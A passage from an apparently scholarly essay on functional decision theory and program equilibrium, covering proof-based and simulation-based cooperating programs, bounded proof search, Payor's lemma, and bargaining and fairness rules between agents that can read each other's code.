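Equation (4) doesn't involve any such order, so this seems to be a fault in the formal version and not in FDT itself. Soares and Fallenstein anticipate the general problem, warning that PA may be too weak to supply the proofs an agent needs when other agents are searching for proofs about that agent. This is the normal situation in a game between agents of this kind.

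### Spurious proofs

The rule about "if" statements with false conditions causes a more basic problem. A proof that an action leads to some outcome can succeed merely because the agent won't take that action. Such a proof is spurious because it doesn't show what the action would have led to.

Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that can choose High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The agent's code returns Low. PA can prove that this agent doesn't choose Med, so PA can also prove that if the agent chose Med, the agent would get 3. Someone who used the algorithm to find the best policy for this agent might therefore get Med, although High is better.

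An agent that runs the algorithm on itself avoids this mistake. Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that if PA proved too early that the agent wouldn't choose some policy, the search would select that policy, contradicting the proof. The agent can therefore cooperate with its copy only if PA doesn't prove that it will.

The protection depends on checking the best outcomes first. Suppose that an agent facing an exact copy begins by looking for a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate I get 0, and if I defect I get 1", and defects if it finds one. If a proof exists, both copies defect and get 1, so the part about defecting is true. The part about cooperating is also true, because the agent doesn't cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem, which is also what lets FairBots cooperate, PA proves the sentence. Both copies then find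 a proof and defect, even though cooperating would have given them 3 each.

Even with the right order of search, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that "PA proves that π implies o" correctly expresses what would happen if the agent chose π. This formula also doesn't cover choices under uncertainty, because Equation (4) compares expected payoffs, and if a coin toss affects the outcome, there may be no single outcome to prove. Replacing proofs with conditional probabilities would bring back the problem of actions the agent never takes, which Spohn's limits were meant to solve.

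### What the results require

The logic behind FairBot and PrudentBot is secure. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has formalised Barasz and colleagues' programs, which have unlimited proof search, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two other projects have done the same for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs, and its automated system proved 40 of the 45 results about how pairs of them play. The other, by Duclaux and colleagues, is about 159,000 lines long. AI agents wrote most of it, but this doesn't make the theorems less reliable, because Lean checks each one.

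But a machine-checked proof can't show that real agents meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each player has the other's actual source code, and that both know this code is what will run. Barasz and colleagues describe this perfectly reliable exchange as artificial. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet".

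The players also need compatible proof systems. FairBots' systems only need to share a common core, and each FairBot can protect itself by using a sound system. The UDT agents need more than that, because searching in different orders can prevent them from proving that their choices match.

Finally, the results assume unlimited search. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general procedure can verify how every possible program behaves. A FairBot that checks proofs one at a time will eventually find the proof that its copy cooperates, because that proof exists. Against DefectBot, it would search forever. To defect, it needs either a limit on the length of proofs or a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. The UDT agent needs the oracle even against its own copy, because it has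 to know that no proof exists for a payoff of 5 before it can look for one for a payoff of 3.

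## What changes when computing power is limited?

Real agents have no halting oracle and can't search for proofs forever. Yudkowsky and Soares analysed ideal agents because solving the agents' equations in a realistic world model would be intractable. They expected bounded versions of the agents to "exhibit similar strengths and weaknesses relative to one another", since an agent that approximates evidential decision theory will still behave differently from one that approximates causal decision theory.

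This seems reasonable for a single agent facing a predictor. It is less clearly reasonable for FDT agents facing one another, because their cooperation depends on their choices matching, and agents that take different shortcuts may choose differently.

### Proofs of limited length

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version of FairBot that can run on a computer. FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

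Two FairBotₖs defect if k is too small for them to complete any proof, but they cooperate if k is large enough. Most people expect defection even when k is large, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to reach the limit without finding a proof. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

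The two programs cooperate when k is large enough. Contrary to the natural guess, neither search has to wait for the other program to finish running. A proof about a program's output doesn't have to follow the program step by step, so it can be much shorter than the run it describes.

Critch's version of Löb's theorem makes this precise. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Then

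If PA ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number k̂, PA ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k)

The limit f(k) must grow fast enough for the proof to fit within it. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) is k. PA can prove from the code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then FairBotₖ finds a proof and cooperates. So the theorem applies, and FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for every k above k̂.

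The proof is short because a single argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines containing the number k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits to write. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, that is 333 digits. The length of the whole proof is therefore a fixed amount plus a multiple of log k, which is far below k when k is large enough. Critch showed that k̂ exists but didn't calculate it.

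Finding the proof may still take a great deal of computation. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a program that tried them all would never finish in practice. Against DefectBot, the search has to cover everything up to the limit, because there is no proof to find. Critch's result makes FairBot computable, but a usable version would need a much better way to search.

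The two programs can cooperate even if their code and proof-search limits differ. Critch's theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided they search further when the other program is longer. They cooperate once both limits are high enough. If one program's limit is too low, it finds no proof and defects. The other then can't prove that its opponent cooperates, assuming its proof system is sound, so it defects too. Both lose the benefit of cooperation, but neither is exploited.

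The proof-based UDT agent, which considers payoffs, unlike FairBot, also still works with a limit when it meets an exact copy. If it reaches the limit without finding a proof for a payoff of 5, it moves on to 3, so it no longer needs an oracle. But the earlier argument that two differently written versions act alike assumed that their searches succeed or fail together, so it doesn't apply if one version can read longer proofs than the other. Critch expected most results of provability logic to have bounded counterparts, but his theorem about cooperation doesn't cover agents that maximise payoffs.

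### Payor's lemma

A lemma due to James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation, for programs with a slightly different rule. Let x be the sentence "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both do". So PA can verify from their code that □(□x → x) → x. The lemma states that x then has a proof:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is also true, by ordinary logic.
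2. PA can therefore turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the programs' rule, □(□x → x) → x. Together with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. PA has now proved □x → x, so it can also prove □(□x → x).
5. By the programs' rule again, x.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem, and Critch's version of it, begin by constructing a sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's lemma doesn't need such a sentence. Its proof also works when proof length is limited, as long as each program can search for proofs somewhat longer than the proofs of x that its rule mentions. But FairBot doesn't follow this rule, so the lemma supplements Löb's theorem without replacing it.

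### Cooperation by simulation

A program can avoid proofs by running the other program. Two programs that always simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program plays against it and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that action, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated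 games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the random cooperation gives DefectBot 5 instead of 1 with probability ε. A principal who makes her program defect with a small probability d gains 2d, but the opponent copies the defection with probability (1 − ε)d, which lowers her payoff by 3(1 − ε)d. If ε is at most 1/3, she gains nothing overall, however large d is, so two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium.

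An FDT agent would also cooperate with this program. Its function's output determines both its real action and its action in the simulation. It gets 3 if it cooperates, while if it defects it gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2 when ε is 0.05. A causal decision theorist who was sure of being outside the simulation would defect, and would usually get 1.

### What simulation can support

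The obvious extension to three players fails because each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε, the chance that a program acts without simulating, is 0.05, the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting the programs control the randomness in their simulations. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the start of the sequence. Every simulated program therefore has a lower count than the program simulating it, so the process must end.

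The programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite, because each level multiplies the number of simulations. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so the expected running time becomes finite if the programs store and reuse results. For policies that are quick to compute, it then grows only as a power of 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of randomness. These programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared randomness, they can support fewer outcomes, because the others may not notice if a player defects occasionally.

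Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Ann has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, in which case it doubles to $6. Bob can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose Ann simulates Bob once and sends the money if the simulated Bob returns $4. If Bob is greedy with probability q, he gets an average of

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

Suppose Ann simulates Bob once and sends the money only if the simulated Bob is fair. If Bob is unfair with probability q, he gets (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which is more than the $2 he gets by always being fair when q is between 0 and 1/2. If Ann simulates him twice and sends the money only if he is fair both times, he gets (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. The second simulation therefore makes always being fair an equilibrium. This works because Bob's program returns the money without simulating Ann. If both programs simulated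 each other, they might never halt.

Some outcomes can't be reached however the simulations are arranged. In another example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, and a pirate who tries to take more is reliably penalized only if both of the others hire a lawyer. Without shared randomness, those two can't make sure they notice the cheating on the same occasions. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely only on simulation can support the equal split, apart from programs that might threaten never to halt. The folk theorem holds even without shared randomness when each action adds a separate amount to each player's payoff, as in the FDT paper's dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

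### Do proofs and simulations work together?

Two agents may use different methods, so it matters whether those methods are compatible. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove from the code that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if FairBot does, whether or not it simulates FairBot. PA can also prove that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot does. Together, these satisfy the condition for Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate.

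Oesterheld also considers a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is closer to FDT, because CIMCIC considers what the other program does given CIMCIC's own output. It cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot without needing Löb's theorem, because the sentence it has to prove follows directly from the other program's code. It also cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, cooperates with none of these programs.

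PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it tests whether the other program defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot a threshold θ, the minimum probability of defection that it must prove. With ε at 0.05, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other if θ is 0.94. If θ is 0.96, PrudentBot defects and FairBot defects 95% of the time, so PrudentBot's average payoff falls from 3 to 1.2 and FairBot's falls from 3 to 0.95. The original PrudentBot, which requires certainty, fails in the same way for any positive ε.

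These proofs assume no limit on proof length. Critch's work suggests that adding a limit matters little for FairBot, but Oesterheld notes that there are still open problems for a bounded PrudentBot.

### When more computing power hurts

Gary Drescher described Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent does worse because it can compute more. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent and has only a general understanding of its decision theory and knowledge of how much computing power it has. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

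As usual, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box. The agent simulates her and learns what she predicted. It then treats the prediction as settled, so it takes both boxes, which gets it $1,000 more either way. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent without enough computing power to simulate her would still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would take only the opaque box, she would expect that, and it would get $1,000,000.

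The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma between a strong FDT agent and a weaker one. If the strong agent simulates the weak one and treats the result as fixed, it defects whatever the result is. The weak agent can work this out, so it defects too, and both get 1. Two equally weak copies would have got 3 each.

In the game of Chicken, the agent with more computing power does worse. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that someone playing against a much more powerful proof-based UDT agent should go straight, because the UDT agent will prove that its opponent won't swerve, and will swerve itself.

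So FDT's advantage over causal decision theory can disappear as the agent's computing power grows, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares expected of bounded agents. Equation (4) doesn't determine whether the advantage must disappear. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the FDT agent sees the million and still leaves the $1,000, because what it sees doesn't change its beliefs P. If the result of a simulation also left P unchanged, the agent would leave the $1,000 here too. But P includes beliefs about the outputs of mathematical functions, and a finished calculation would ordinarily change those beliefs. The commenter who gave the Chicken example calls leaving them unchanged "logical updatelessness", and says that nobody knows how to achieve it in general.

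More computing power doesn't always hurt. The Alignment Forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* presents a formal model by Slepnev in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so each can in some sense predict the other. The proof-based UDT agent takes one box for the right reasons in one of the two cases the post works through, and takes both boxes in the other.

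### Deciding how long to think

One response is to choose a policy before calculating too much. UDT 2, a variant of UDT 1.1, does this. It treats policies as programs and decides for itself how long to think about which one is best. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it could think briefly, choose the policy "take one box whatever I calculate later", and stick to it. The predictor could foresee the brief calculation, so she would fill the box.

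UDT 2 can also choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding. To choose well between acting early and waiting, it needs early beliefs that at least reflect how unreliable they are. Otherwise it may settle on a bad policy before noticing the problem.

The leading theory of such beliefs is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by treating them as prices in an imaginary market. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the prices converge over time, the price of every provable sentence approaches 1, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.

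Logical induction's guarantees are about the long run. With unlimited time, two agents would each end up with accurate probabilities for what the other's program outputs, provided both programs halt. But agents in a game have limited time, and *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about beliefs at short times. An agent with a day to think can't tell from the theory whether a day is enough. *Foundations of rational agency*, part of a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, adds that logical induction has flaws when agents use it to make decisions.

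A UDT 2 agent would ideally have early beliefs that allow for everything later calculations might show, so that a policy chosen early would already include a sensible response to each result. No one has found a way to construct such beliefs. Even if two agents both had good early beliefs, those beliefs could differ, and the agents would then choose incompatible policies. Deciding early also encourages hurried commitments.

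### Agents that take different shortcuts

An agent that only approximates FDT doesn't compute the function in equation (4). Suppose one agent estimates payoffs from random samples, while another considers only the few policies that look most promising. Both are trying to follow FDT, but they compute different functions. If dependence required computing exactly the same function, neither agent's choice would depend on the other's, and both would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

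Yudkowsky and Soares's view that errors only weaken dependence is convincing for random faults. Even if a cosmic ray might strike a calculator, its display is still good evidence of what another calculator shows for the same sum, because both are built to compute the same function. Agents that take different shortcuts are more like calculators that round differently. The calculators agree on most sums but disagree every time on some, so an agent would need to know whether its current problem is one where the shortcuts give different answers.

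*Foundations of rational agency* suggests that agents might count as dependent if they tend to make the same decisions across some class of problems, or if they have similar source code. It also calls for a rigorous account of source code similarity. FDT agents would need such an account too, because agents can often agree without being subjunctively dependent.

### Which results survive small errors?

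Random slips do little harm to exact copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each copy decides to cooperate but defects by accident with probability e, independently of the other. Each gets an average of 3 − e − e², or about 2.99 if e is 0.01. Cooperating remains better as long as the dependence between the copies stays above the threshold for partial dependence, which is at most 1/2 with these payoffs.

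Programs that condition on each other can be far more sensitive. Suppose that every program about to cooperate has a 1% chance of defecting instead, including when it runs in a simulation. Let c be the probability that an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with another one. It must satisfy

c = 0.99 × (ε + (1 − ε)c)

| Players | Probability that each cooperates |
|---|---|
| Exact FDT copies | 99% |
| ε-grounded FairBots, ε = 0.2 | 95% |
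| ε-grounded FairBots, ε = 0.05 | 83% |
| FairBots that require proof of certain cooperation | 0% |

Slips build up along the chain of simulations, so a smaller ε, which loses less to defectors, also makes the programs less tolerant of slips. Ordinary FairBots stop cooperating altogether, because neither can prove that the other is certain to cooperate. They can cooperate again if each requires only a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.99. PA can then prove that each program tries to cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates often enough, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both try to cooperate.

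Errors in estimating payoffs are harmless when one option is clearly best. Copies that compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection still cooperate if each estimate is wrong by less than 1. But suppose two drivers get 10 each if both keep left, 10.1 each if both keep right, and nothing if they choose different sides. If one driver overestimates the payoff for keeping left by 0.2, or 2%, it keeps left while the other keeps right. Both then get nothing, although each chose an option that would have paid within 1% of the best if both had chosen it.

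## Is the equilibrium unique?

The equilibrium is not unique in general. Two drivers who must keep to the same side of the road have two equilibria, even though they want the same thing. Uniqueness is harder to get when the players want different equilibria. How many equilibria remain under FDT depends on the kind of game.

| Players and game | One possible payoff for each player? | One possible outcome? |
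|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in a symmetric game | Yes | Yes, apart from ties |
| Different agents who can pay one another | No, though all efficient outcomes have the same total | Only if they share a rule for dividing the total |
| Different agents in general | No | No |

Uniqueness is easy to establish for exact copies because there is a single highest symmetric payoff, and a shared deterministic rule can break ties between policies that achieve it. When the agents differ, equation (4) determines each agent's policy given its graph, but several combinations of policies and accurate graphs may each be self-consistent.

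### Dividing money

Utility is transferable when the players care only about money, value each dollar equally, and can pay one another. Every Pareto-optimal outcome then has the same total payoff, so the players can disagree only about how to divide it.

One proposal is to use the Shapley value. If the players join a group one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the group's earnings, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. With two players, each gets what it could earn alone plus half of what they gain by working together.

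For example, suppose Ann owns a right-hand glove, Bob and Carl each own a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for $60. Ann completes a pair if she arrives second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so her value is $40. Bob completes a pair only in the order Ann, Bob, Carl, which is one of the six orders, so his value is $10, and so is Carl's.

The players might still reject this division. Ann and Bob receive $50 between them, but they could leave Carl out and share $60. Treutlein considers it important that no subgroup can do better alone under a compromise, since such a subgroup seems likely to leave. The only division that meets this condition here gives Ann the whole $60, because if Bob or Carl received anything, Ann could offer the other one a slightly better deal. So one reasonable principle gives Bob $10 and another gives him nothing. Equation (4) contains neither principle,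 and FDT agents could disagree about which to use.

### Two folk theorems

Even more outcomes are possible when the agents can't transfer money to each other. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium in 2004. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the condition shared by this theorem and several later ones. A combination of payoffs can occur in equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee for itself.

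To support such an outcome, each principal submits a program that plays its part if the other program is the intended one. Against any other program, it holds the opponent to the minimum payoff. A principal who changes only her own program therefore can't gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the condition. In another equilibrium, Row always cooperates and Column defects two thirds of the time, so Row gets 1 on average and Column gets about 4.33. Row's principal has no reason to submit a different program, because Column's program would respond by always defecting, which would leave Row with at most 1.

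Treutlein proves a similar result for dependency equilibria, in which each action must have the best expected payoff given that the player takes it. An outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium of the game. This generalises a theorem of Spohn's to players who are unsure of one another's values.

The reason is easiest to see when the outcome doesn't involve randomising. Spohn's definition allows any pattern of dependence in the limit, so we can choose one in which the others play their Nash strategies whenever a player departs from the outcome. The player would then get at most her Nash payoff, which is no more than the outcome already gives her.

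The minimum in Treutlein's theorem is a Nash payoff, which is never lower than what a player can guarantee. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier (7, 6, 2 and 0), a driver can guarantee only 2, by swerving. Two programs could therefore support an equilibrium in which each driver swerves about 38% of the time and gets 3. Treutlein's theorem doesn't cover this outcome, because in every Nash equilibrium of Chicken at least one driver gets more than 3. It does cover the outcome where both get 14/3, although each would get 6 if both swerved.

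Neither theorem applies to FDT agents without further assumptions. If the principals are exact copies following FDT, they will leave mutual defection together, because changing one program changes both. But if each principal's choice of program is independent of the other's, FDT agrees with the Nash test, and every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem remains possible. The dependency equilibria remain equilibria only where the dependence that supports them really exists. The theorems therefore show that neither reading source code nor correlation between choices is enough to produce a good outcome, but they don't show that FDT agents will do badly.

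### A bargaining problem with two fair answers

Equilibrium selection is the problem of how players come to play the same equilibrium when a game has several. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes two versions. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on a better outcome and need a way to reach it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually a problem of this kind, and programs that cooperate conditionally can solve it. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different Pareto-optimal outcomes. DiGiovanni sees no obvious guarantee that more capable agents will overcome bargaining problems, because the obstacle is the other agents, who become more capable too.

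For example, suppose that Ann and Bob can reach any combination of payoffs in the region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 0), where Ann's payoff comes first. If they don't agree, both get 0. Along the edge from (50, 50) to (100, 0), Bob loses one unit for each unit Ann gains. From any other point in the region, at least one of them can gain without the other losing.

There are two well-known rules for choosing a point:

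- *The Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement. If Ann gets x on the sloping edge, the product is x(100 − x). This is highest at x = 50, so the solution is (50, 50).
- *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Ann could hope for 100 and Bob for 50, so Ann must get twice as much as Bob. The solution is (66.7, 33.3), which gives each of them two thirds of their maximum.

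Both rules always give a Pareto-optimal point, treat the players alike when their positions are interchangeable, and give the same result whatever units we use for each player's utility. They differ in how extra options affect the result. If Ann could never get more than 50, both rules would give (50, 50). Adding the options between (50, 50) and (100, 0) changes nothing under the Nash rule, because (50, 50) is still available and new options matter only if one of them is chosen. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule Ann should get more, because the best she could hope for has doubled while Bob's prospects are no worse. Both arguments are reasonable, and Ann and Bob can each sincerely prefer the rule that gives them more.

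The seemingly simpler standard of equal payoffs depends on the units we choose for each agent's utility, and utility has no natural unit. In the units above, equality gives (50, 50). If we measured Ann's payoffs in units twice as large, her maximum would be 50, the same as Bob's, and the equal division would be the outcome we have been calling (66.7, 33.3).

Treutlein reviews both rules and concludes that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an outcome that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. Treutlein also shows that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium when disagreement means playing a Nash equilibrium. But this isn't a reason to prefer it, because the folk theorem implies that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and every other agreement that is better for both players than disagreement are also dependency equilibria in this game.

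If each player insists on the rule that favours them, Ann demands 66.7 and Bob demands 50. These add up to more than the 100 available, so they fail to agree and both get 0. This can happen even if neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Suppose they choose simultaneously whether to insist or accept the other's rule. If Ann accepts, she gets 50 for certain. If she insists, she gets 66.7 when Bob gives way and nothing when he doesn't, so she should insist if she thinks the chance of his giving way is above 75%. Bob should insist if he thinks the chance of Ann giving way is above two thirds, so if both are this confident, both insist and get 0.

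DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study outcomes of this kind, which they call subjective equilibria, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 gives the first principal 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other's program to give way when it reads a program that always insists on its own principal's preferred slot. Both then submit programs that always insist, and there is no meeting. The programs can read each other, but neither can change after it has been submitted.

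Accurate beliefs don't make the equilibrium unique either. If Ann insists a third of the time and Bob a quarter of the time, each is indifferent between insisting and giving way, so this is a Nash equilibrium. They collide one time in twelve. Half the time both give way, which wastes some of what they could have had. On average Ann gets 50 and Bob gets 33.3, and either of the two bargaining solutions would be at least as good for both.

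### Would ideal reasoners converge on one rule?

Some people expect good reasoners to avoid such collisions, a hope that resembles Hofstadter's argument about superrational players. If there is one rational rule for dividing gains, everyone who reasons well enough will find it, and if there isn't, they may still recognise the same focal point. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a way of bargaining that he thinks gives everyone "an incentive to obey the Galactic Schelling Point and be fair about it". He doesn't say where that point lies. He asks the reader to suppose a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, and hopes that knowing how to implement such a definition would help with finding one.

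DiGiovanni calls a common version of the hopeful view the "Fair Policy". An agent with this policy commits to asking for a fair share and refuses offers more often the less fair they are. He grants, for the sake of argument, that all agents who want a fair outcome have the same one in mind. But he replies that an agent that adopts the Fair Policy still needs a reason to think its counterpart will adopt it too, or at least respond sensibly to it.

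One such reason would be that the counterpart runs the same decision procedure, so that one agent's choice of the Fair Policy settles the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will be this similar. Sharing a decision theory isn't enough, because FDT agents can still have different inputs or take different shortcuts. We also can't assume that there is a single best way to bargain that all agents will converge on. How well a way of bargaining works depends on the opponent, and agents may have met different opponents or have different beliefs about the ones they might meet. They may also have to bargain before they are anywhere near ideal.

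Another reason would be that the counterpart will see the Fair Policy and choose its best response. But the agent with the Fair Policy deliberately doesn't adapt to its counterpart, since an agent that gives in to every demand is easy to exploit. The counterpart can reason the same way and make a fixed demand of its own, perhaps a greedy one.

Choosing a policy from one's prior beliefs, as FDT and UDT do, doesn't remove the problem. Two such agents both avoid adjusting to what they learn about the other's demand, so they are effectively back in a simultaneous-move game. Each does best to be aggressive if it expects, under its prior, that the other will probably give way. Their priors need not be the same, a point DiGiovanni also credits to Demski.

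The argument applies especially to FDT, because the earlier problem of differing goals arises again. Suppose that in Ann's graph, Bob will use whichever rule she uses. She picks Kalai-Smorodinsky, which favours her. If Bob's graph makes the same assumption about her, he picks Nash, which favours him. Both graphs are wrong, and both players get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can at least agree on what counts as making the same choice. Here, the players could choose alike by using the same rule or by each using the rule that favours them, and only the first avoids this outcome.

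Ann and Bob might try to choose a rule before learning which position they will occupy. If each thinks both positions are equally likely, the average payoff is 50 everywhere on the sloping edge, including at (50, 50) and (66.7, 33.3). Exact copies could break this tie in the same way and avoid a collision, but agents that aren't copies would need some other reason to break it the same way.

DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and expects greedy demands to be uncommon, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. This seems right, and it suggests a weaker form of the hopeful view. If Ann believes that at least a quarter of the agents in Bob's position would insist on (50, 50), she does no better by demanding 66.7. A fairness rule can therefore last once enough agents follow it. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could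 last in the same way, so this argument supports fairness only as a convention, and two agents from different populations could follow different conventions when they bargain.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Even if the players can't agree on what is fair, they may be able to avoid the worst outcome. Yudkowsky starts from a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that you always cooperate. You would get 9, which is better than 8, and the other player would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can read your source code will offer you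 only this deal.

But if the other player sincerely thinks that 12 each is unfair, refusing every other deal leaves both players with 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept a deal that is unfair to you only if the other player also does worse than at the point you consider fair. For instance, you could accept (10, 11), because the other player would have got 12 at that point. Nobody then has a reason to fake a self-serving idea of fairness.

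The same principle gives a probability of acceptance when Bob can only accept or reject Ann's demand. Bob considers (50, 50) fair, and Ann demands 66.7. If Bob accepts with probability a, Ann expects 66.7a, which is less than 50 whenever a is below 0.75. So Bob accepts with a probability just under 0.75, which gives Ann slightly less than 50 on average and Bob slightly less than 25. If Ann had demanded all 100, Bob would have to accept with a probability just under 0.5, although he would gain nothing from accepting.

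Once Ann has demanded 66.7, this policy gives Bob 25, while always accepting would give him 33.3. But if Ann could predict that he would always accept, she would have good reason to demand 66.7, whereas against his actual policy she does slightly better by offering (50, 50). An FDT agent in Bob's position would compare these policies by what Ann would demand under each one. If she would demand 66.7 whatever his policy, he should accept.

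Instead of using probabilities, Yudkowsky imagines each player preparing a series of offers, each more unfair to that player and worse for the other than the last. Starting from (50, 50), Bob might be willing to go to (49, 44), then (48, 38), then (47, 32). Starting from (66.7, 33.3), Ann might go to (60, 33), then (53, 32.5), then (47, 32), where the two series meet. Both players do worse than under either fair solution, but far better than if both had insisted on their own fair solution.

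A commenter on the post suggests dropping the penalty, so that each player gets what the other considers its fair share. Ann would get the 50 that Bob considers fair for her, and Bob would get the 33.3 that Ann considers fair for him. This is better for both than (47, 32), and neither can gain by exaggerating, since a player's own idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff. Another commenter objects that this also makes the result fragile, because a player who loses nothing by cutting the other's share might do so out of the slightest spite or by random error. Even a small penalty gives each player a reason to treat the other well.

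*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that generalises Yudkowsky's idea, gives each player a utility function and a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The fair sets are again given as part of the problem. Yudkowsky's rule therefore rewards players for being honest about what they consider fair, but doesn't make the equilibrium unique. If Ann and Bob both consider (50, 50) fair, neither gains by demanding more, and the same is true if they both consider (66.7, 33.3) fair.

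The players also have to be willing to take part in a gradual procedure like Yudkowsky's. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that is confident another AI will back down. If the first agrees to the procedure, the second will know that a clash can no longer do much damage, and may demand more than it otherwise would have. The first therefore opts out. The second could promise not to raise its demand, but to make the promise credible, it would have to show what it would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place. That may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

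### Making disagreement cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the damage from conflicting demands without changing the demands themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, because a country without one can be invaded. When both countries send armies, the payoffs are as follows.

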